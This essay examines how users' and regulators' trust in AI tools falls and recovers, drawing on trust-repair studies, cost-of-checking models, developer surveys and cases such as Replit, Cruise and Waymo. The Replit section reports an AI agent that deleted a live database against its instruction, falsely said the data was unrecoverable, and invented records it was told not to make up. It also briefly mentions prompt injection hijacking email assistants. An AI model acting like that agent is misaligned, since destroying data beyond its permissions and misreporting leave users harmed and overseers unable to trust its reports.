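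Apologies, explanations and promises all repair trust less well as failures pile up, according to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which a robot's promise to do better restored more trust than an explanation, but *WSM-Aware HRI* cites another in which trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. This makes it risky to have a chatbot promise never to repeat a mistake, because nobody can guarantee that a language model won't repeat it.

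People may trust a chatbot more if it corrects its own errors than if another source does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected the error. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert.

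Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction prevented damage to Drew's credibility. But they measured trustworthiness only at the end and had no group in which the error went uncorrected, so they can't tell how much the error reduced trust in Drew or whether Drew regained any. The earlier work they summarize implies a more demanding standard. After repeated failures, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a robot, but showing that the system had improved could raise trust above its original level.

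The kind of error also affects how much trust is lost. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, 17.5% of reactions to a hallucination (an invented answer) expressed a complete or lasting loss of trust, compared with 9.2% of reactions to an ordinary factual error.

An explanation that restores trust can still leave the user worse off. Dzindolet's students relied more on an aid once they knew why it might err, even though that reliance wasn't justified. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises similar results for AI advice. Explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and citations can increase trust even when the cited source barely supports the answer. Access to the sources may help people find errors, but only if they open them.

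### Why people accept wrong answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people received wrong advice from an AI and could answer that they didn't know. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the AI, got fewer right, and were more confident. Some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Paying for accuracy partly corrected this, so they evidently could have used their own judgement but hadn't made the effort.

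Relying on an AI can also make it harder to stop relying on it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating an AI's output. When they got stuck, they turned to it even more, though they were ashamed of depending on it and frustrated by its confident mistakes. They had lost some trust in the AI without reducing their reliance on it. A study that measured only trust or only reliance would not have shown this.

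The results conflict partly because studies differ in whether people find out about errors. Dietvorst's and Dhuliawala's participants saw the truth after every prediction, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never learn that the answer was wrong. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people's reliance on a chatbot depends more on how noticeable its recent errors were than on any stable attitude of trust.

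Stakes matter, but they don't guarantee good judgement, since Dietvorst's participants gave up money by betting on themselves. Expertise also seems to make people rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. People who are sure of their own ability tend to rely on AI too little (disuse), while beginners, who have less to compare its answers with, tend to rely on it too much (misuse).

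The cost of checking may explain much of the rest. If an answer is wrong with probability *p*, an uncaught error costs *L* and a check costs *c*, then checking pays only if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong appointment in a reply costs the user of an email assistant $20, checking a reply takes $1 worth of time, and checks catch nine errors in ten. If 10% of replies are wrong, checking prevents an average loss of $1.80 per reply, so it is worth doing. If an update cuts the error rate to 2%, checking would prevent a loss of only 36 cents, and the user sensibly stops. The share of replies sent with errors then rises from 1% to 2%, even though the user is better off overall.

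That reasoning fails under attack, because the user estimates *p*, the chance of a mistake, from ordinary email. An attacker can raise *p* to nearly 1 for a single message, and the loss *L* may be the contents of the inbox. A user who stops checking because mistakes are rare also stops looking for attacks.

### Does a security breach do more damage?

An email assistant might send an invoice to the wrong person by mistake, or because a stranger's hidden instruction told it to. There is very little evidence on whether users would lose more trust in one case than the other. In the closest experiment, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people were given security tasks and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly manipulated to give some bad advice. The researchers studied whether participants would follow the bad advice, which depended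 partly on how familiar the task was. They did not study how participants would have reacted to an accidental error.

Research on other failures suggests that the cause could affect trust. People judge a machine's apparent motives as well as its skill. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) found that users lost more confidence in a voice assistant's ability, goodwill and integrity when it did the wrong thing, or nothing, than when it failed to notice they were speaking to it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which blaming a robot's failure on outside factors repaired the most trust, while blaming it on a lack of integrity repaired the least.

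Users might forgive a breach more readily than an ordinary mistake because a criminal fooled the assistant, or less readily because the company knew about prompt injection and still gave the assistant access to their mail. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same misdirected invoice, telling one that the assistant had made a mistake and the other that a stranger had tricked it, and comparing how much mail each group let it handle a month later.

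Many breaches, including an attack like EchoLeak, would not affect trust when they happen, because the victim doesn't notice them. An employee's daily experience of Copilot, and therefore their trust in it, would have been the same if Microsoft's defences had been much better or much worse. Trust in an assistant's security that rests only on everyday use is therefore unwarranted under Jacovi's definition, even when the assistant is secure.

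## What lost trust costs

The fifth premise of the argument for early protection is that users who encounter failures stop trusting the system, which then loses much of its value. Whether it loses that value depends on what those users do next. Someone who stops trusting an email assistant can delete it, or keep it and read every reply before it goes out. Checking every reply takes longer than trusting the assistant, but it may still be quicker than writing them all without it.

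### Minutes saved and minutes lost

Suppose an AI tool saves a worker 20 minutes on each task. An error that nobody notices costs 300 minutes later, and checking a result takes 12 minutes. A check always finds the error, but the worker then has to do the task by hand and loses the saving. If the tool gets a share *p* of tasks wrong, the average gain per task in minutes is

- without checking: 20 − 300*p*
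- with checking: 20(1 − *p*) − 12
- without the tool: 0

With a 2% error rate, unchecked use gains 20 − 6 = 14 minutes, and checked use gains 19.6 − 12 = 7.6 minutes. The gains are equal when 280*p* = 12, an error rate of about 4.3%.

| Share of results that are wrong | Gain without checking | Gain with checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 7.8 | Use it without checking |
| 2% | 14 | 7.6 | Use it without checking |
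| 4.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 | Either |
| 10% | −10 | 6 | Check everything |
| 50% | −130 | −2 | Don't use it |

When a tool's error rate is below 4.3%, distrusting it wastes time. A worker with 20 such tasks a week who checks a tool with a 2% error rate gives up about two hours of savings a week, and one who abandons it gives up more than four and a half. Above 4.3%, checking the tool is better than trusting it. At 10%, a worker who trusts it loses 10 minutes per task, while one who checks it gains 6. Abandoning the tool is also better than trusting it at that rate, but it is the best choice only above 40%.

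A late repair may also help less than the company hopes. In the model, if an update cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, a worker who was checking and now stops gains 8 more minutes per task, while one who keeps checking gains only 1.6. Until workers trust the system again, the company gets only a fifth of the possible benefit. Participants in Dhuliawala's betting game were slow to raise their bets again after a run of confident errors.

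The more time an unnoticed error wastes, the lower the error rate at which checking saves time. If an error wastes 3,000 minutes instead of 300, that rate is about 0.4%. Attacks are harder to include in this calculation because they may be both very rare and very damaging. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack that wastes 1,000 hours if nobody catches it. That lowers the average gain from unchecked use by another 6 minutes, from 14 minutes to 8, which is barely more than the gain with checking.

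### More use, less trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share who said they used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But trust in these tools fell between 2024 and 2025.

Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work. Of the 33,244 who answered, 3.1% trusted it highly and 29.6% somewhat, while 26.1% distrusted it somewhat and 19.6% highly. Total trust was 33%, down from 43% a year earlier (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*). Distrust rose from 31% to 46%, Shein (2025) reported in *Stack Overflow*. Stack Overflow has since said that it added a neutral answer in 2025, which makes the comparison less exact.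 But a neutral answer would draw people away from both sides, so it can't explain the rise in distrust.

The 2025 survey also suggests why. 66% of developers said they were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% by the extra time it took to debug AI-generated code. In the model, almost-right answers are the harmful kind because they are the most likely to get past a quick look.

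Stack Overflow (2026) changed the question to ask how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow", and 14,304 answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
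| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable, because the 2025 question offered degrees of trust and distrust, while most of the 2026 answers attach a condition to trust. Stack Overflow added up the four 2026 answers that begin "I trust it" and reported that 87% had some trust in AI's output, a huge increase from 31% the year before. (Its own 2025 results give 33%.) But a developer who accepts only what is easy to verify hardly depends on the tool, and 6.6% chose the one answer that clearly describes depending on it when mistakes would have serious consequences. The new question doesn't show that trust kept falling either. Favourable attitudes towards AI tools dropped from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and were at 62% in 2026.

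These surveys are also weak evidence about developers in general. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and that people who often use the website are more likely to see the survey. The group of respondents changes each year, so average trust could fall because sceptics who had avoided AI began to use it, even if nobody changed their mind.

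### Where the loss goes

These figures fit the model, in which lost trust doesn't have to mean lost use. A developer who stops trusting the tool and starts checking its output still counts as a user.

Putting the survey numbers into the model gives a rough illustration. The example assumes 100 developers, an error rate of 2%, and that users who trust the tool never check it while all other users always do. With 62 users, of whom 43% trust the tool, the group gains about 642 minutes when each user does one task. With 79 users, of whom 33% trust it, the group gains about 767 minutes. The total rises by a fifth even though the gain per user falls from 10.4 minutes to 9.7. If trust had stayed at 43%, the total would have been 818 minutes. A chart of user numbers would show the growth but not the roughly 50 minutes lost to lower trust.

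If the real error rate had been above 4.3%, the same fall in trust would have *saved* time. Stack Overflow didn't measure how often the tools were wrong, so its surveys can't show whether the rate developers faced was above or below 4.3%. But 66% complained of almost-right answers, so I doubt the rate was far below that.

There is better evidence that people check what agents do. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. The share using agents at work had nearly doubled in a year, from 31% to 59%. Fewer strongly agreed that they worried about agents' accuracy (47%, down from 57%) or security (44%, down from 56%). Even so, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

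Distrust also keeps people from handing work over to AI. In the 2025 survey, 76% of respondents had no plans to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, where a mistake reaches customers at once. A year later, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that only 20% of the developers who used AI used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, argues in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that the gap between adoption and confidence affects how quickly AI can spread. His company sells businesses a product meant to make AI more trustworthy, so he has a reason to stress the gap. He may still be right, but the surveys don't show how much faster use would have risen with more trust.

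### What Claude users worry about

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers a wider range of people. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries answered questions from a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. The questions covered what they hoped for from AI, and then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Anthropic also used Claude to sort the answers, and one person could be counted under several worries.

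Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Anthropic's unreliability category includes invented facts, false citations and the burden of checking. One respondent quoted in the report said an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". The 12 minutes in the model represent that tax.

In a separate count over the whole interview, 37% of interviewees mentioned unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four fifths of them had experienced it themselves. Only 22% mentioned better decisions as a benefit. Of the five pairs of benefits and harms that Anthropic compared, this was the only one where more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. Nearly half of lawyers had experienced unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the most actual benefit to their decisions.

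All of these people were still using Claude, and 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. Worry about unreliability evidently doesn't make everyone leave. But the interviews didn't include anyone who had already left because of it, so they can't measure how many people do. Worry about jobs, not unreliability, was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

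### Replit loses a database and gains users

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it. Earlier, the agent had filled a database with invented people, although he had repeatedly told it not to make up data.

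Lemkin described all this in public as it happened, and the story spread widely. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Like Microsoft after the objections to Recall, Replit changed the structure of its product. It began to separate the database an agent works on from the one customers use, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code.

Replit kept growing after one spectacular failure. Its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in June 2025 to about $150 million in September, and Lemkin himself went on building with it. In Stack Overflow's surveys, Replit's share rose from 5% in 2025 to 27% in April 2026, but the first question was about ready-made assistants and agents and the second about tools for building software without code, so the two groups of respondents differ. The whole market was also growing quickly, and nobody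 knows how Replit would have done without the incident.

The damage was limited because the data came back, the fix was quick and easy to understand, and most users had lost nothing themselves. Some users may have sensibly concluded that they should keep backups, a form of distrust that takes little effort.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Replit's customers decided for themselves whether to stay. Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, needed permission from the state.

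On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her as well. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and started to pull over, as it was meant to do after a minor crash. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped. She survived with severe injuries.

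When Cruise staff met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day, people at Cruise already knew about the dragging. The staff played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that they had relied on the video to show it, and that a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and didn't find that staff had set out to deceive the DMV. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging only from another agency.

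On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless rides across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other senior people and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

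Not all of the $10 billion can be put down to lost trust. General Motors gave growing competition and the cost of expanding as its reasons, and Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash. But the suspension took away a year in which Cruise could have made money and added driverless miles. Meanwhile Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits and expanded in the same city, so officials and riders hadn't given up on driverless taxis in general. Waymo hadn't dragged anyone under a car, though, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the crash and how much from the way Cruise reported it.

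A few weeks before the crash, Cruise had published an analysis in which its cars collided less often than human ride-hail drivers. That average was little help once California officials doubted what the company told them. The public also seems reluctant to trust companies. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts to do so.

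### Waymo's average and Waymo's freeways

Waymo was also suspended three years later, though without a dispute over disclosure like Cruise's. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a freeway. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no collision or injury.

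The order covered only California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways everywhere. They had been using freeways in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). In California, safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides twice in 2026, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

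Less than two months earlier, Waymo had reported that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The reduction amounted to 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers.

This was the company's own analysis, but an outside one reached the same general conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports findings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) objects that crash data are much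 harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

So was California judging average reliability and getting it wrong? I don't think it was judging the average at all. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere. Suppose a driverless car has 0.65 on ordinary roads but 8 in construction zones, which make up 1% of its miles. Its average is

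0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 8 ≈ 0.72

That is 82% below the human rate, even though the car is twice as dangerous as a human driver around road workers. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are worse than people in construction zones. But the example shows that the DMV can't answer its question from the company's average. The Princeton team that measured agents' reliability kept safety out of its overall score for a similar reason.

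Other features of the incidents also matter more to a regulator than their effect on an average would suggest. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, as one would expect of cars that run the same software, whereas when one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may not. The mistake had also come back after Waymo's corrections, so officials had less reason to believe that the next correction would work. The people most at risk were construction crews and police officers, who had never agreed to depend on the cars.

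The narrow order left Waymo's service on city streets running, so the company kept most of what made it useful while it worked on the part that had failed. This is much like taking one permission away from an AI agent. The order could still do harm on balance. If passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now go with human drivers, and if the 82% holds on freeways, more of them will get hurt. Both sides would need the figure for freeways, which an average over all roads doesn't provide.

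With both Cruise and Waymo, an agency withdrew its consent, so neither case shows what the public thought. The withdrawal took effect at once for every passenger, including those who would happily have ridden the next morning.

### What happens after a data breach

Security failures might differ from accidents, and economists have studied what happens to companies that lose customers' data. Most have compared the return on a company's shares after it announces a breach with the return expected from the wider market's movements.

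Companies usually lose little of their market value after a security breach. In 2004 Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan estimated that companies lost about 2.1% within two days of announcing one. In 2006 Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang found a drop of about 0.6% after breaches of personal data, and it faded within days. In 2021 Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found significant losses for shareholders when attackers took customers' financial information, and little effect otherwise.

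Customers can react more strongly than investors. Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika (2018) studied a retailer that had announced a data breach, and compared customers whose data had been exposed with customers whose data had not. Spending by the exposed customers fell by about a third relative to the others. Some of them kept buying from the retailer but switched to a sales channel the breach hadn't affected, much as some developers use AI to write code but keep it away from live systems.

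That is one retailer, and people can stop using a shop more easily than many other businesses. Equifax, an American credit bureau, lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. Its share price fell by about a third within days but recovered in about two years, and its revenue still grew slightly in 2018. Its customers were banks and other lenders, not the people in its files, and those lenders kept buying credit reports.

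None of these studies is about AI, and people might be more or less frightened by a language model that leaks mail than by a stolen database. But the studies do suggest where to look for the cost. An individual who pays for an email assistant can cancel it after a breach, as the retailer's customers could. An employee whose company chose the assistant usually can't, and has to keep using it with less trust. The plumber and everyone else who wrote to that employee have no account to close, so their losses wouldn't show up in the number of users, and would affect the developer's revenue only through lawsuits and fines.
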